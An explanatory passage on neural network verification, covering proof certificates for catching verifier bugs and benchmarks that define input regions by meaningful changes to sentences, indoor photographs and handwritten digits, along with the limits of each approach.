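To address bugs, a verifier can produce a proof certificate, which records its reasoning in a form that a separate, simpler program can check. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers, so they cannot be used to test most others. The competition's organisers hope to require certificates eventually. But checking a certificate for the network in exact real arithmetic does not show that the deployed network is robust.

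### Regions based on meaning

To avoid proving the wrong property, researchers can define the input region by meaningful changes instead of a fixed distance. Ladner and colleagues describe three such benchmarks:

- For sentence classifiers, the creators altered characters and words and used a language model to rephrase whole sentences. They converted all versions of a sentence to lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them.
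- For indoor photographs, the region covers every pixel value that occurs as the camera moves or turns slightly.
- For handwritten digits, a second network generates slanted versions of an image, and the verifier checks the ball around the numbers that control the slant.

These regions can still contain meaningless inputs. A box around several versions of a sentence also contains points that match no sentence, so some counterexamples may be false violations. In 2026 the best verifiers refuted 662 of the 1,080 sentence properties, but these figures alone do not show how many of the counterexamples correspond to real text. The camera benchmark lets each pixel vary separately, so its boxes include images that no camera movement could produce. The digit benchmark avoids such pixel combinations, but its proofs cover only the slants that the second network can generate.
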